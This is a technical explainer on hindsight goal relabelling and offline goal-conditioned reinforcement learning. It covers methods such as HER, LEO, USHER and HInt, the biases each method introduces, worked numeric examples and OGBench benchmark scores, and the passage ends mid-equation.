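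The obvious choice is the task on which the run earned the most reward. This works badly when some tasks pay more than others. Here are two runs and their returns on two tasks:

| Run | Return on task 1 | Return on task 2 |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 | 1 |
| B | 8 | 4 |

The highest-reward rule assigns both runs to task 1, so task 2 gets no relabelled data, even though run B is the worse run for task 1 and the better one for task 2.

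Adding a constant b to every run's return on task 1 doesn't change which behaviour is best at that task, because every run gains equally. But once b is large enough, R₁ + b exceeds R₂ for every run, and the rule assigns every run to task 1. A good rule should give the same labels whatever b is.

Eysenbach and colleagues derive such a rule from a standard assumption in inverse reinforcement learning. An agent pursuing task ψ produces a run τ with a probability proportional to exp(R_ψ(τ)), multiplied by the probabilities of the world's responses. Dividing by the total over all possible runs, Z(ψ), makes the probabilities add up to 1. By Bayes' rule, the probability that the agent was pursuing task ψ is then

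q(ψ | τ) ∝ p(ψ) · exp(R_ψ(τ) − log Z(ψ))

where p(ψ) is how common the task is. The world's responses have the same probabilities under every task, so they cancel. The term log Z(ψ) equals the best return that any policy can get on the task, counting a bonus for varied actions. The rule therefore compares a run's return with what the task has to offer. Adding b to all the returns on a task also adds b to log Z, and the two cancel.

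A learner can't sum over all possible runs, but it can estimate log Z as the logarithm of the average of exp(R) over a batch. (The formula printed in the paper leaves out this logarithm, so anyone who implements it should put it back.) For the two runs above, the estimates are log((e¹⁰ + e⁸)/2) = 9.43 for task 1 and log((e¹ + e⁴)/2) = 3.36 for task 2. If both tasks are equally common, the rule gives:

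| Run | R − log Z, task 1 | R − log Z, task 2 | Probability of task 1 | Probability of task 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.57 | −2.36 | 95% | 5% |
| B | −1.43 | 0.64 | 11% | 89% |

The learner draws the new label at random with these probabilities, so it usually labels run A with task 1 and run B with task 2.

Eysenbach and colleagues tested the log Z correction by adding a constant to the rewards for one task in a set for a simulated running robot. Without the correction, the rule assigned too many runs to that task, and the resulting policy was much worse. The constant made no difference when the rule included log Z.

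Multiplying a task's rewards still affects the labels. If task 1's rewards were ten times as large, run B would score 20 points below run A instead of 2, and its chance of being assigned to task 1 would drop to almost zero.

Li and colleagues' main rule avoids this by using only the ranking of runs, which stays the same when the rewards are multiplied by any positive number. For each of several randomly drawn tasks, the rule computes the share of recent runs that the new run equals or beats. It then relabels the new run with the task that has the highest share. In the example, run A ranks first on task 1 and second on task 2, so it is relabeled with task 1, and run B is relabeled with task 2.

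Ranking a run against many others takes time, so Li and colleagues also offer a faster rule, which is to pick the task with the largest *advantage*. The advantage is the run's return on a task minus the current policy's estimated return on that task.

One experiment measured how well each rule could recover a known task. A simulated point had to reach a goal, avoid an obstacle and save energy, and each task set the positions of the goal and obstacle and the weights on the three objectives. A trained policy attempted 1,000 random tasks, and each rule chose from 100 candidate tasks. The ranking rule came close to the true energy weight, with some noise. The advantage rule was slightly more precise but failed when the energy weight was large. The highest-reward rule did poorly.

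Given a curved path, the ranking rule also placed the imaginary obstacle inside the curve, since only an obstacle there makes the detour worthwhile. HER could move the goal to the end of the path but could not select a matching obstacle. In training, the ranking and advantage rules both did better than no relabelling and than relabelling with random tasks in all five test environments, and they beat HER in the two where it applied.

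HER's "final" rule is a special case of Eysenbach and colleagues' formula. If the reward is 0 when a run ends in the goal state and minus infinity otherwise, the formula gives all the probability to the state where the run ended. With ordinary rewards, it spreads the probability over several goals. For single transitions, the formula uses a Q-value instead of the return, so the new goal can come from another run.

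In a small grid, for example, one run went from A to B and another went from C to D, crossing the first. With the formula, both B and D counted as likely goals from A, and Q-learning then learned to reach every goal. With the final rule, Q-learning reached only the goals in the top row.

On the six goal-reaching tasks, this method learned at least as fast as every other rule in the comparison. On two much stricter versions, where success was very rare, it was the only rule that made progress. But the future rule in this comparison chose only from the next four states and added one copy per transition, so the method was not tested against the best setting from 2017.

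Eysenbach and colleagues also prove that relabelling with their formula never moves the data further from the ideal combination of runs and tasks. This seems to conflict with their finding that relabelling everything often hurt, but the proof is only about the data and doesn't guarantee that a network will learn more from them.

### Updating every goal at once

If the list of goals is finite, the learner may not have to choose. Matthews and colleagues call their revival of the all-goals update LEO (Learning Everything all at Once). Its network takes only the state, without a goal, and outputs a value for each action under every goal. It learns by reducing

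(r(s′) + γ · max over a′ of Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a))²

This looks like ordinary Q-learning, but r and Q are now vectors with one entry per goal, and the maximum is separate for each goal. The commanded goal doesn't appear anywhere. Suppose an agent in a building game steps up to a tree, with a discount of 0.99:

| Goal | Reward | Best value in the next state | New target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stand next to a tree | 1 | Not needed, goal reached | 1 |
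| Collect wood | 0 | 0.80 | 0.79 |
| Make a pickaxe | 0 | 0.30 | 0.30 |

One step updates all three goals, whichever one the agent was pursuing.

Matthews and colleagues tested LEO on Craftax, a game of mining, crafting and fighting with a new world in every run. They defined 512 goals, such as holding five pieces of wood, standing next to a furnace or reaching a certain dungeon level. LEO handled all of them with its 34% slowdown, whereas relabelling with each one would make an hour of LEO's training take 11 days.

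PPO did poorly on the full game. So did PQN, a variant of Q-learning, when it learned only from commanded goals. Adding HER to PQN helped slightly. LEO, which also builds on PQN, did much better than all three. Most runs miss their commanded goal, but LEO can still learn from whatever else happened in them.

On Craftax-Classic, a simpler game with 136 goals, LEO beat plain PQN but lost to PQN with HER and to PPO. In training runs on random subsets of the 512 Craftax goals, PPO's average success fell steadily as the subset grew, while LEO's stopped falling at about 150 goals.

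Even on the full game, LEO was often worse than the other methods at easy goals. Matthews and colleagues attribute this to *late fusion*, where the goal enters the calculation only at the end, when the agent reads off the part of the output for that goal. The network must compute values for all 512 goals from one shared description of the state, whereas a network that takes the goal as an input can use its whole capacity for that goal.

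Their solution, Dual LEO, trains both kinds of network on the same stream of experience. In one version, the agent chooses actions by the weighted average

0.3 × Q(LEO) + 0.7 × Q(goal-input network)

Suppose the agent has found coal only while pursuing other goals. The goal-input network learns only from commanded goals, so all its values for coal are near zero and LEO's values determine the action. When the agent later pursues coal, LEO's rough guidance may be enough for it to succeed occasionally. The goal-input network learns from those successes, and its values for coal grow until they determine the action instead.

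This happened with coal in the experiments. The LEO part learned early to find it but never did so reliably, while the goal-input part learned a strong policy. PQN without LEO did not learn this goal. Another version of Dual LEO uses PPO to choose actions and trains it to imitate the ones LEO rates highest. This version had the best final results on both games. Dual LEO still fails to learn many goals, however. After a billion steps, the averaging version made a stone pickaxe in the full game 87% of the time but almost never made an iron one.

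LEO's values often grew without limit until they were restricted to between 0 and 1, the range of possible returns. LEO also needs the reward for every goal after every step. If those rewards take a lot of computation, the learner can update a random subset of the goals each time. Dual LEO did about as well when it updated 60% of the goals as when it updated all of them.

For continuous goals, a designer can lay a grid over the goal space and replace each goal with the nearest grid point. Matthews and colleagues did this for a simulated four-legged robot in two mazes. LEO did best in the smaller maze and about as well as HER in the larger one.

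The approach doesn't scale to goals with many coordinates. With 20 grid points per coordinate, a floor position described by two numbers needs 400 outputs, but an arm position described by six needs 64 million. Continuous actions require more computation, because the policy has to output a separate action for each goal. Updating the policy for all goals cut training speed by about 70%.

### Many goals from one batch

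Contrastive reinforcement learning also updates on many goals at once, but it takes them from the batch instead of a fixed list. Suppose a batch contains 256 transitions, each paired with a state that the same run reached later. The critic turns each state and action into one list of numbers and each later state into another, then scores every combination by comparing the two lists. This takes 512 network calculations and gives 256 × 256 = 65,536 scores. Training raises each transition's score with its original later state relative to its scores with the other 255.

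Because the goals come from the batch, this method doesn't need a finite list of them, so it suits a robot whose goals are places or camera images. It is less suitable for goals such as washing the dishes. Matthews and colleagues point out that many states can satisfy such a goal and one state can satisfy several goals, whereas contrastive methods assume that each state corresponds to a single goal. LEO can handle these goals and any reward function, including one that gives reward for getting closer to the goal.

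There is little direct evidence on which works better. In tests, LEO beat the contrastive method in the smaller maze and did about equally well in the larger one.

### Which method to try first

The choice depends mainly on how many goals there are and whether a run can achieve them:

| Goals | Method to try first |
|---|---|
| Positions or other states, too many to list | HER with the future rule and k = 4 |
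| The same, but far from anything the agent has reached | HER, with hindsight goal generation to choose the practice goals |
| States, with no reward function available | Contrastive reinforcement learning |
| Around a hundred conditions, mostly easy | PPO on commanded goals, or HER with a mix of achieved and random goals |
| Several hundred conditions that are cheap to check, some of them hard | Dual LEO |
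| Weighted combinations of rewards | The ranking or advantage rule, relabelling about half the data |

The boundary between a hundred conditions and several hundred is based on two versions of one game, so it may be different in other settings. If the list is near that boundary, it is worth running both methods briefly and comparing their success on easy and hard goals separately, since an average can hide LEO's weakness on the easy ones.

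## When relabelled experience misleads

A set of true records can still give the learner a false picture if it contains too many of one kind, and relabelling with achieved goals selects records by how they turned out. (This section assumes that the recomputed rewards are correct, which may not hold when a language model judges the runs.)

### Lucky steps

Suppose an agent can try to reach a goal g in two ways. A risky step reaches g with probability 0.1 and otherwise drops the agent into a pit it can't leave. A safe route always reaches g in two steps. Reaching g earns a reward of 1, and the discount factor is 0.9. The risky step is worth 0.1. The safe route is worth 0.9 because its reward comes one step later and is discounted once.

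Suppose the learner puts the label g only on runs that reached g. Every risky step with this label then comes from a successful run, because the failed runs are labelled "pit" instead. The learner values the risky step at 1.0 and prefers it to the safe route, so the agent fails nine times out of ten. *USHER* (Schramm, Granados and colleagues, 2022) calls this a survivorship bias.

HER also stores each transition with its commanded goal, which puts some of the failures back into the data. If the agent tries the risky step 100 times while aiming for g, it succeeds about 10 times. Relabelling adds a second copy of each success, so 20 of the 110 copies are successes and the estimate is about 0.18. This is still too high, but the agent now chooses the safe route.

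The data for g includes failures only if the agent was aiming for g when it failed. Suppose it tries the risky step 1,000 times while pursuing 100 different goals, ten times for each. About 100 tries land on g and are relabelled with g in hindsight. The agent was aiming for g in only ten tries, and one of those succeeds. Now 101 of the 110 copies labelled g are successes, the estimate is 0.92, and the agent goes back to the risky step. The bias can therefore be worst when there are many goals, which is also when relabelling is most useful.

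The error disappears if the learner picks the replay goal without looking at what happened afterward. If it scores all 1,000 tries for g, it finds 100 successes and gets the correct value of 0.1. A random sample of the tries gives the same value on average, so the all-goals update doesn't have this bias.

Schramm and colleagues derive the size of the distortion. In simplified notation, the learner sees the next state s′ with probability

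P(s′ | s, a, g) = P(s′ | s, a) × P(g | s′) / P(g | s, a)

where P(g | s′) is the chance that hindsight will pick g as the replay goal once the agent has reached s′, and P(g | s, a) is the same chance before the outcome is known. For a risky step that lands on g, this gives 0.1 × 1/0.1 = 1. For one that ends in the pit, P(g | s′) is 0, so the learner never sees it.

In a deterministic environment, s and a determine s′, so the two probabilities are equal and there is no distortion. Blier and Ollivier (2021) prove in *Unbiased Methods for Multi-Goal RL* that HER is unbiased in such environments, as long as every goal is reachable from every starting state. This helps explain why HER did so well on simulated robot arms.

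They also prove that HER can fail when an action's outcome is random. In any world with finitely many states, one can add an action that sends the agent to a random state and freezes it there. HER will overestimate this action for every goal, because wherever the agent lands, the action looks like a good way to get there. In their experiments, the agent learned to take this action every time.

Relabelled experience may have misled an agent if the value predicted at the start of a run is well above the return the agent then gets. The agent's behaviour can also reveal the problem. In one of Schramm and colleagues' tests, a simulated car had to pass a traffic light, and the HER agent learned to run the red light.

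### Correcting for luck

Choosing goals independently removes the bias but brings back an old problem, which is that almost every copy is a failure. Blier and Ollivier's algorithm, δ-DQN, avoids this by splitting the update into two parts. With a finite list of equally likely goals, the updates are:

q(s, a, m(s)) ← q(s, a, m(s)) + η

q(s, a, g) ← q(s, a, g) + η·(γ · max over a′ of q(s′, a′, g) − q(s, a, g))

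Here m(s) is the goal that the current state satisfies, g is a goal drawn at random, and η is the learning rate. The top line gives credit for the achieved goal without waiting for a random draw to match it. The bottom line passes value back from the next state. Its goal is chosen independently of s′, so lucky outcomes aren't overrepresented. On average, the two updates cancel when q equals the true value times the number of goals.

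δ-DQN learned to reach goals in the world with the freezing action. But its estimates are noisy, because value still travels back to earlier states only through randomly drawn goals. It learned to move a robot arm to a point, but failed to learn to push a box, which HER managed. Since these robot tasks are deterministic, HER had no bias there for δ-DQN to remove.

USHER keeps HER's achieved goals and corrects for them with weights. Its value function takes two goals, the one the policy is pursuing and the one that determines the reward, and hindsight replaces only the latter. This matters because the chance of ending up at g depends on where the policy was trying to go. The learner mixes hindsight goals with a share α of goals drawn at random, and gives each copy the weight

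W = P(g | s, a) / (α·P(g | s, a) + (1 − α)·P(g | s′))

Suppose the data contain 100 copies of the risky step with goal g, of which 50 got the label in hindsight and 50 at random. All 50 hindsight copies are successes, as are 5 of the random ones. With α = 0.5, the weights are:

| Outcome | Copies | Weight | Weighted copies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Landed on g | 55 | 0.1/(0.05 + 0.5) = 0.18 | 10 |
| Fell into the pit | 45 | 0.1/(0.05 + 0) = 2 | 90 |

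The estimate drops from 0.55 to the correct 0.10.

In practice, a network has to estimate these probabilities, and extreme weights make learning unstable. Schramm and colleagues therefore limit the weights to a range around 1, which makes learning steadier but leaves some bias. They got the best performance with limits of about 0.77 and 1.3, which would lower the estimate in this example only to 0.42.

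These are some of their results:

| Task | HER | USHER |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing a ball, with a 50% chance of wind (simulated) | 55% | 75% |
| Driving a wheeled robot around obstacles (simulated) | about 50% | nearly 100% |
| The same on a physical robot | 4 of 10 goals | 6 of 10 goals |

The driving task had a short route to the goal that was sometimes blocked. The HER agent kept driving into the obstacle, while the USHER agent hit it once and then went around. The result on the physical robot is weak evidence, since a difference of two goals in ten could easily be chance. The robot also replayed action sequences from the simulator without reacting to what it sensed.

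On three deterministic arm tasks, USHER did about as well as HER, so the correction seems to do little harm where it isn't needed. It requires about 2.5 times as many network evaluations per update. The proof assumes that the state contains everything relevant. The wind in the throwing task violated this assumption, because it stayed the same throughout a run and the robot couldn't observe it. USHER still did better than HER there, but it underestimated its returns.

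Some simpler corrections are less reliable. *ARCHER* (Lanka and Wu, 2018) gives relabelled transitions different rewards from real ones to offset the optimism. *Bias-Reduced Hindsight Experience Replay with Virtual Goal Prioritization* (Manela and Biess, 2019) points out that ARCHER treats all relabelled transitions alike, even though many need no correction. Schramm and colleagues also reject an earlier method, Bias-Corrected HER. Its derivation assumes that the next state is independent of the replay goal, which is false when the learner picks that goal from what happened next.

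### Successes in which nothing happened

When an untrained arm misses the box it is supposed to push, relabelling rewards it for leaving the box where it is. All 50 steps of the run count as successes, whatever the arm was doing. This probably limited PPO's performance on the robot arm.

Unlike the problem with luck, this one can occur even when the relabelled values are correct. If the box is already on its target, the arm should leave it alone, but the robot will rarely face that situation when someone gives it a real goal. These empty successes fill the training batches, and a network that learns from them may also leave the box alone when it is not on its target.

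Before storing relabelled transitions, Manela and Biess filter out those whose new goal was already satisfied before the action. They tested this on three simulated tasks in which an agent had to pick up a ball and throw it at a target. Plain HER had a success rate near zero on all three, and the filter raised it on each. The unfiltered agents mostly predicted higher returns than the filtered ones, despite doing worse.

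The filter also removes some useful examples. Suppose the arm pushes a box to a new place at step 20 and then leaves it there. The filter keeps the steps up to the push but discards the later ones, which show how to keep the box in place. This matters little for throwing a ball at a target, but more for a task in which the object has to stay put. Keeping a small share of these copies may be better than deleting them all.

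Checking whether the object moved doesn't work if it can move by itself. In air hockey on a tilted table, the puck slides down towards the robot's end whether or not the robot hits it. Relabelling then rewards the robot for missing the puck, because it counts the puck's arrival at the bottom as reaching the goal.

Chuck, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Null Counterfactual Factor Interactions for Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, handle this case by asking what would have happened if the robot hadn't been there. One object interacts with another if removing it would change the probability of the other's next state. Their program tests this with a learned model of the world:

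1. Predict how likely the puck's observed movement was, given everything on the table.
2. Predict it again with the paddle removed from the model's input.
3. Record an interaction if the difference in log-likelihood exceeds a threshold.

If the model gives the puck's movement a probability of 0.6 with the paddle and 0.01 without it, the log probabilities differ by log(0.6/0.01) = 4.1, which is strong evidence that the paddle hit the puck. If the puck was just sliding, the two probabilities should be about equal.

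The program then links interactions over time into chains. If the action moved the arm, the arm hit one block, and that block hit another, then the action influenced the second block too. The method, called HInt (hindsight relabelling using interactions), relabels a run only if such a chain connects the robot's actions to the target object. It picks the new goal from moments after the chain reached the object.

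The model needs some examples of the world with objects missing, or a way to simulate their absence. In a test where half the cases were real interactions, its error rate was 5.1% for a robot arm pushing a block, 7.2% in a simulated kitchen and 11.3% in air hockey. The best of four earlier methods had error rates of 6.2%, 19.7% and 14.3%.

HInt learned at least as efficiently as the methods Chuck and colleagues compared it with, including plain HER, and up to four times as efficiently. Learned interactions worked about as well as the simulator's record of which objects had touched. However, the main comparison didn't include a filter that only checks whether the object moved. For a block that only the agent can move, that check may provide most of the benefit with much less computation. HInt is also of little use to a walking robot with no object to move, and a car or drone should avoid contact.

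### Rewarding the arm for reaching the object

Filtering empty runs leaves few examples early in training, because the arm so rarely touches anything. Romio, Melchiades and colleagues (2026), in *Enabling Option Learning in Sparse Rewards with Hindsight Experience Replay*, therefore add a second objective, which is to bring the gripper to the object. The reward is

r = (1 − C)·r_goal + C·r_object

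where r_goal is 0 if the object is at the goal and −1 otherwise, r_object is 0 if the gripper is at the object and −1 otherwise, and C sets how much the second part counts.

2HER relabels experience in two ways. It replaces the goal with a later position of the object, as HER does. It also replaces the object's position with a later position of the gripper, so a movement that missed the object becomes an example of how to reach an object in a different place.

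Adding an imaginary box to stored experience goes further than ordinary relabelling, because it changes a fact about the world as well as the goal. The gripper's path towards the box is still realistic, since a box has no effect on the arm until they touch. But the arm would have pushed a real box, and the stored movement doesn't show that.

Romio and colleagues tested 2HER with a hierarchical agent, which learns several sub-policies called options and a policy for choosing between them. These are the final success rates with four options, averaged over five training runs:

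| Task | No relabelling | HER | 2HER |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing | 11% | 11% | 90% |
| Sliding | 35% | 24% | 76% |
| Pick-and-place | 7% | 13% | 42% |

The 11% for pushing may just come from runs in which the target started close to the box, since the figure was the same with two, four and eight options.

Romio and colleagues show that 2HER helps this kind of agent, but they don't show that ordinary HER fails at pushing. DDPG with HER, which has no options, solved a very similar task almost perfectly in 2017. The 2HER test was also easier in one respect, because the box started every run within a training session in the same place. 2HER was also combined with two other changes, a filter that skips runs in which the object barely moved and a gradual reduction in the number of relabelled copies. The table doesn't separate their effects from that of the second objective.

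The combined reward can also change which policy is best. In the sliding task, the puck has to leave the gripper to reach the target, but the r_object part penalises the robot as soon as the puck leaves. A designer who uses such a reward should measure success only by the original goal, and could reduce C to zero once the arm reliably reaches the object.

### Rewards from several recorded steps

Multi-step returns pass information about a success back to earlier steps faster than one-step updates do. If a run reaches the new goal on its third step, a three-step target gives the success signal to all three steps at once.

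The recorded actions, however, were choices for a different goal. Yang, Lyu and colleagues (2021), in *Bias-reduced Multi-step Hindsight Experience Replay for Efficient Multi-goal Reinforcement Learning*, calculate how far this pulls an n-step target away from the correct value in a deterministic world:

bias = Σ γⁱ · [Q(sᵢ, π(sᵢ, g), g) − Q(sᵢ, aᵢ, g)], for i = 1 to n − 1

Each term compares what the current policy would do for goal g with what the agent actually did. The sum starts at the second action because the learner is estimating the value of the first. With n = 1, the sum has no terms, so there is no bias.

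In the corridor run, the agent stepped from cell 2 to cell 3, stepped back, and then walked to cell 5. For goal 5, the value of stepping right from cell 3 is −1 and the value of stepping back is −2.94, a difference of 1.94. With a discount of 0.98, the two-step bias is 0.98 × 1.94 = 1.90, which is the gap between the correct value for the run's first step, −1.98, and the two-step target, −3.88.

In Yang, Lyu and colleagues' experiments, performance clearly fell when n was large, and it fell more for a robot hand than for pick-and-place with an arm. They propose two remedies. One is to average the targets for different numbers of steps, giving less weight to the longer ones:

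target = Σ λⁱ·yᵢ / Σ λⁱ, for i = 1 to n

where yᵢ is the i-step target and λ is between 0 and 1. For the corridor run with n = 2 and λ = 0.5, this gives −2.61. The detour still lowers the estimate, but by only a third as much.

The other remedy replaces the later recorded steps with a learned model's predictions of where the current policy would go if it were pursuing the new goal, so the extra rewards come from actions chosen for that goal. This removes the detour but adds the model's errors. Across eight simulated robot tasks, both methods needed less data than HER to learn.

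Wu and Chen (2023), in *Bias Resilient Multi-Step Off-Policy Goal-Conditioned Reinforcement Learning*, found that these remedies work only for small numbers of steps. They also identified a problem in tasks where the agent has to stay at the goal. If a puck slides across its goal and off the other side, a multi-step target counts the penalties after the puck leaves, so even being at the goal gets a low value. Bootstrapping then spreads this low value to all the states that lead there.

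Wu and Chen limit this error with a truncation technique. To handle detours, they train the value function to favour the higher targets in the data. If two runs share a first step, but one then takes a detour and the other goes straight to the goal, the estimate moves towards the direct run. A recorded action may also be better than what the current policy would have done, in which case the learner benefits from the longer target. With these changes, learning improved even with ten-step targets.

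The study covers only deterministic worlds. This matters because when chance affects the outcome, the highest targets may come from luck instead of better actions. Applied to the risky step over the pit, the method could favour the one success in ten and bring back the bias that the earlier corrections remove.

Importance weights are another possible fix, but Wu and Chen point out that they can cancel the benefit of multi-step updates. If the policy is deterministic and would have chosen a different second action, everything after the first step gets a weight of zero, which leaves the learner with one-step updates.

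### Values that grow without limit

One-step updates can also fail because of bootstrapping, since an estimate that is too high can raise its own target, which raises the estimate again. This is more likely with relabelled data, which may contain few examples of what happens when the agent follows its current policy for the new goal.

Suppose a step leads from s to s′, and neither state can lead to the goal, so both values should be 0. The network represents the two states similarly, and its estimate for s′ is always 1.1 times its estimate for s. With a discount of 0.98, each full update multiplies the estimate for s by 0.98 × 1.1 = 1.078. An initial error of 0.1 grows to about 4 after 50 updates and to about 180 after 100. Training on steps onward from s′ could pull the estimate back down, but nothing corrects it if the data has no such steps labelled with this goal.

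The remedy is to restrict the estimates to possible returns. A designer can clip the targets, as Andrychowicz and colleagues did, or pass the network's output through a sigmoid, which maps any number to between 0 and 1. The sigmoid suits tasks in which reaching the goal gives the only reward, 1, and ends the return. Matthews and colleagues found that LEO needed such a bound because layer normalisation, a common way of keeping a network's internal signals at a steady scale, did not stop its values from diverging.

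A bound stops the estimates from growing without limit but doesn't make them accurate. In the example, the estimate for s could still climb to nearly 1 when it should be 0. If the estimates for many actions end up near the bound, the agent can no longer tell which action is best. It may still need more data with the relevant goal or a slower target network.

Removing one bias can also cause instability. When Schramm and colleagues tried the independent-goal approach of Blier and Ollivier, the values at achieved goals rose without limit until the learner drew a random goal nearby, then crashed to zero and began rising again. The update always raises the value at the achieved goal, but only a random goal close to it can lower that value, and such draws are rare in a continuous space. USHER avoids this by using hindsight goals in both parts of the update.

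### Checks for a practitioner

1. **Repeat some actions.** In a simulator, return to a few stored states and repeat the recorded action 20 times in each. If the outcomes differ enough to change whether a goal is satisfied, relabelling with achieved goals can overvalue luck. Compare it with randomly drawn goals, an all-goals update or USHER.
2. **Compare predictions with results.** At the start of each test run, save the predicted value for the commanded goal, then compare the average prediction with the average discounted return. Do this separately for easy and hard goals, since errors in opposite directions can cancel.
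3. **Count the empty successes.** Measure the share of relabelled transitions whose goal was already satisfied before the action. If they make up most of the data, filter them and train again.
4. **Start with one-step targets.** Add more steps only once the system works, and keep them only if the final success rate holds up. Faster progress at the start isn't enough.
5. **Plot the largest and smallest estimates.** Work out the possible range of returns by hand and draw it on the same graph. Estimates outside the range are certainly wrong, and estimates that crowd against a limit deserve a closer look.
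6. **Offer a known gamble.** Before using the agent on a physical robot, give it a simulated choice between a safe route and a risky shortcut with known odds. If it takes the shortcut when the safe route has the higher expected return, its values are wrong even if its average success rate looks good.

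## Learning from a fixed dataset, and for rewards that are not goals

The learners described so far could collect more data from the robot or simulator, so a wrong estimate eventually led to a poor run, and data from that run corrected the estimate. In *offline* learning, the learner trains on a dataset collected beforehand and never acts. The data might be a year of logs from a robot that no longer exists.

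*OGBench* (Park, Frans and colleagues, 2024) defines offline goal-conditioned learning as learning to reach any state from any other in as few steps as possible. The stored runs contain no rewards or commanded goals, so the learner has to take its goals from the stored states.

### Drawing goals from the dataset

The value function and the policy need different goals. These are Park and colleagues' usual settings for methods based on Q-learning:

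| Source of the goal | Value function | Policy |
|---|---|---|
| The current state | 20% | 0% |
| A later state of the same run | 50% | 100% |
| A random state from the dataset | 30% | 0% |

When the goal is the current state, the value function learns the value of reaching a goal. Later states from the same run are also used as goals, as in HER's future rule, but for the value function, nearer states are more likely to be chosen. With a discount of 0.99, the goal is about 100 steps ahead on average, unless the run ends sooner. Random states let the learner combine parts of different runs. They also provide examples of failure, as commanded goals do in HER, because most runs never reach them.

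It is less clear why the policy should train only on goals from the same run. Park and colleagues found that this usually worked better, even on tasks that require the agent to combine several runs. On such tasks, the policy has to handle combinations of state and goal that it never saw in training, an ability they call "magical". They used random goals for the policy only when the recorded runs were very short (half of the goals were random) or consisted of aimless exploration (all were random).

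### Actions that no run contains

Q-learning's target uses the highest estimated value among all actions in the next state, including actions never tried there. Suppose ten untried actions all have a true value of −10, and the network's estimate for each is independently equally likely to be 3 too high or 3 too low. The chance that at least one is too high is 1 − 0.5¹⁰, or 99.9%. The maximum is therefore almost always −7, which makes the target −1 + 0.99 × (−7) = −7.9 instead of −10.9. An agent that could act would try the overrated action and correct its estimate, but an offline learner keeps the error and passes it back to earlier states.

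*Implicit Q-learning* avoids the problem by never evaluating an untried action. It fits the value of a state to the recorded actions only, but gives more weight to the ones that did better. If x is the target minus the current estimate, the loss is

κ·x² when x is positive, and (1 − κ)·x² when x is negative

Suppose a dataset contains two actions from the same state equally often, with values of −4 and −10. Ordinary averaging (κ = 0.5) gives −7. With κ = 0.9, the estimate is 0.9 × (−4) + 0.1 × (−10) = −4.6, which is close to the value of the better action.

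OGBench includes two goal-conditioned versions of IQL. GCIQL first averages over what happened after each action and then favours the better actions. GCIVL skips the averaging and favours the better next states directly, so it can't distinguish a good choice from good luck. For example, suppose the only action recorded in a state is a risky step that reaches its goal one time in ten and otherwise ends in a pit. If GCIVL gives successes a weight of 0.9 and failures a weight of 0.1, the successes count for 0.1 × 0.9 and the failures for 0.9 × 0.1. These are equal, so GCIVL values the state at 0.5 instead of 0.1.

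The policy must stay close to the data too. One way is to copy the recorded actions, with more weight on those that led to a more valuable state. Another is to maximise

Q(s, π(s, g), g) + α·log π(a | s, g)

where a is the recorded action. The first term favours actions with high estimates, and the second penalises the policy for making the recorded action unlikely. Park and colleagues tuned α separately for each type of dataset, and its best value for GCIQL ranged from 0.003 to 1.

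Caution can't make up for a dataset that is too narrow. Park and colleagues generated demonstrations of an arm moving one cube and added different amounts of random noise to the expert's actions. Success reached 99% with the right amount of noise but was only 6% with none, presumably because perfect demonstrations never show what to do after a near miss. Someone who plans to reuse data offline should therefore vary the robot's behaviour, even if this makes the recorded runs less efficient.

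### What it takes to join runs

Combining parts of different runs, or *stitching*, matters even when every recorded run is perfect. For example, each run might show an arm moving only one cube, while the new goal requires moving two in a row.

The runs must pass through nearly the same state, including anything that affects what happens next, such as whether a walking robot is upright. As in the corridor example, the value learner must also train on goals from outside the run and estimate the best continuation instead of the recorded one.

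OGBench tests whether an agent can combine separate runs by pairing datasets for the same maze. In one dataset, each run crosses large parts of the maze. In the other, no run is longer than four cells, so the agent may have to join up to eight runs to reach a goal.

### OGBench: tasks, methods and scores

The benchmark has 85 datasets in eight types of environment. A point, a four-legged "ant" or a humanoid navigates mazes, and the ant also dribbles a football. A robot arm stacks cubes, operates a drawer and a window with locks, or solves a puzzle in which pressing a button also switches its neighbours. The largest puzzle has 24 buttons and about 17 million configurations. The last environment is a drawing program with materials such as sand and fire. Each task has five test goals.

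Park and colleagues compared six methods. Besides GCIVL and GCIQL, they tested:

- **GCBC**, which copies the recorded action when given a later state of the run as the goal.
- **QRL**, which learns a distance between states. It pushes random pairs of states as far apart as it can while keeping each recorded step about one unit long, so that the distance between two states approaches the length of the shortest route.
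- **CRL**, the contrastive method, which estimates where the recorded behaviour leads.
- **HIQL**, which trains two policies from GCIVL's value function. One picks an intermediate goal 10 to 100 steps ahead, and the other picks actions to reach it.

These are some of the success rates, in percent, averaged over eight training runs:

| Task | GCBC | GCIVL | GCIQL | QRL | CRL | HIQL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
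| Point, large maze | 29 | 45 | 34 | 86 | 39 | 58 |
| Ant, large maze, long runs | 24 | 16 | 34 | 75 | 83 | 91 |
| Ant, large maze, short runs | 3 | 18 | 7 | 18 | 11 | 67 |
| Ant, maze with teleporters | 26 | 39 | 35 | 35 | 53 | 42 |
| Humanoid, giant maze | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| One cube | 6 | 53 | 68 | 5 | 19 | 15 |
| Two cubes | 1 | 36 | 40 | 1 | 10 | 6 |
| Four cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
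| Puzzle, 9 buttons | 2 | 6 | 95 | 1 | 3 | 12 |
| Puzzle, 24 buttons | 0 | 10 | 12 | 0 | 4 | 3 |

No method is best everywhere. HIQL and CRL do well in mazes, and GCIQL does well with objects. When the recorded runs are short, CRL falls from 83% to 11%, which is consistent with it estimating only what the recorded behaviour would do. But GCIQL, which aims for the best continuation, also falls, from 34% to 7%, so that aim isn't enough by itself.

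The teleporters send the ant to one of three exits at random, one of which is a dead end. Park and colleagues attribute the low scores of HIQL and QRL in this maze to a bias toward expecting lucky outcomes. This is plausible, but GCIVL has the same bias and did better in this maze than in the ordinary one, so the scores don't clearly show that the bias is the cause.

Some of the low scores with objects occur because a goal is defined as a complete state. Vélez García and colleagues addressed this by letting the user choose which coordinates count.

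Results for a single goal can also mislead. On an older dataset for the large ant maze, with one test goal, GCIQL beat QRL by 64% to 37%. On OGBench's dataset, with five goals, QRL beat GCIQL by 75% to 34%.

### The best results of 2026

Long tasks are hard partly because value estimates depend on other estimates. With one-step updates, the value of a goal 1,000 steps away rests on a chain of about 1,000 estimates, and an error anywhere in the chain can spread. Jeon and Lee (2026), in *Recursive Value Learning for Long-Horizon Offline Goal-Conditioned RL*, shorten the chain with a method called DCRL. If the value of reaching g from s is γ raised to the number of steps, the value of a recorded route is the product of the values of its parts:

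V(s, g) = V(s, w) × V(w, g)

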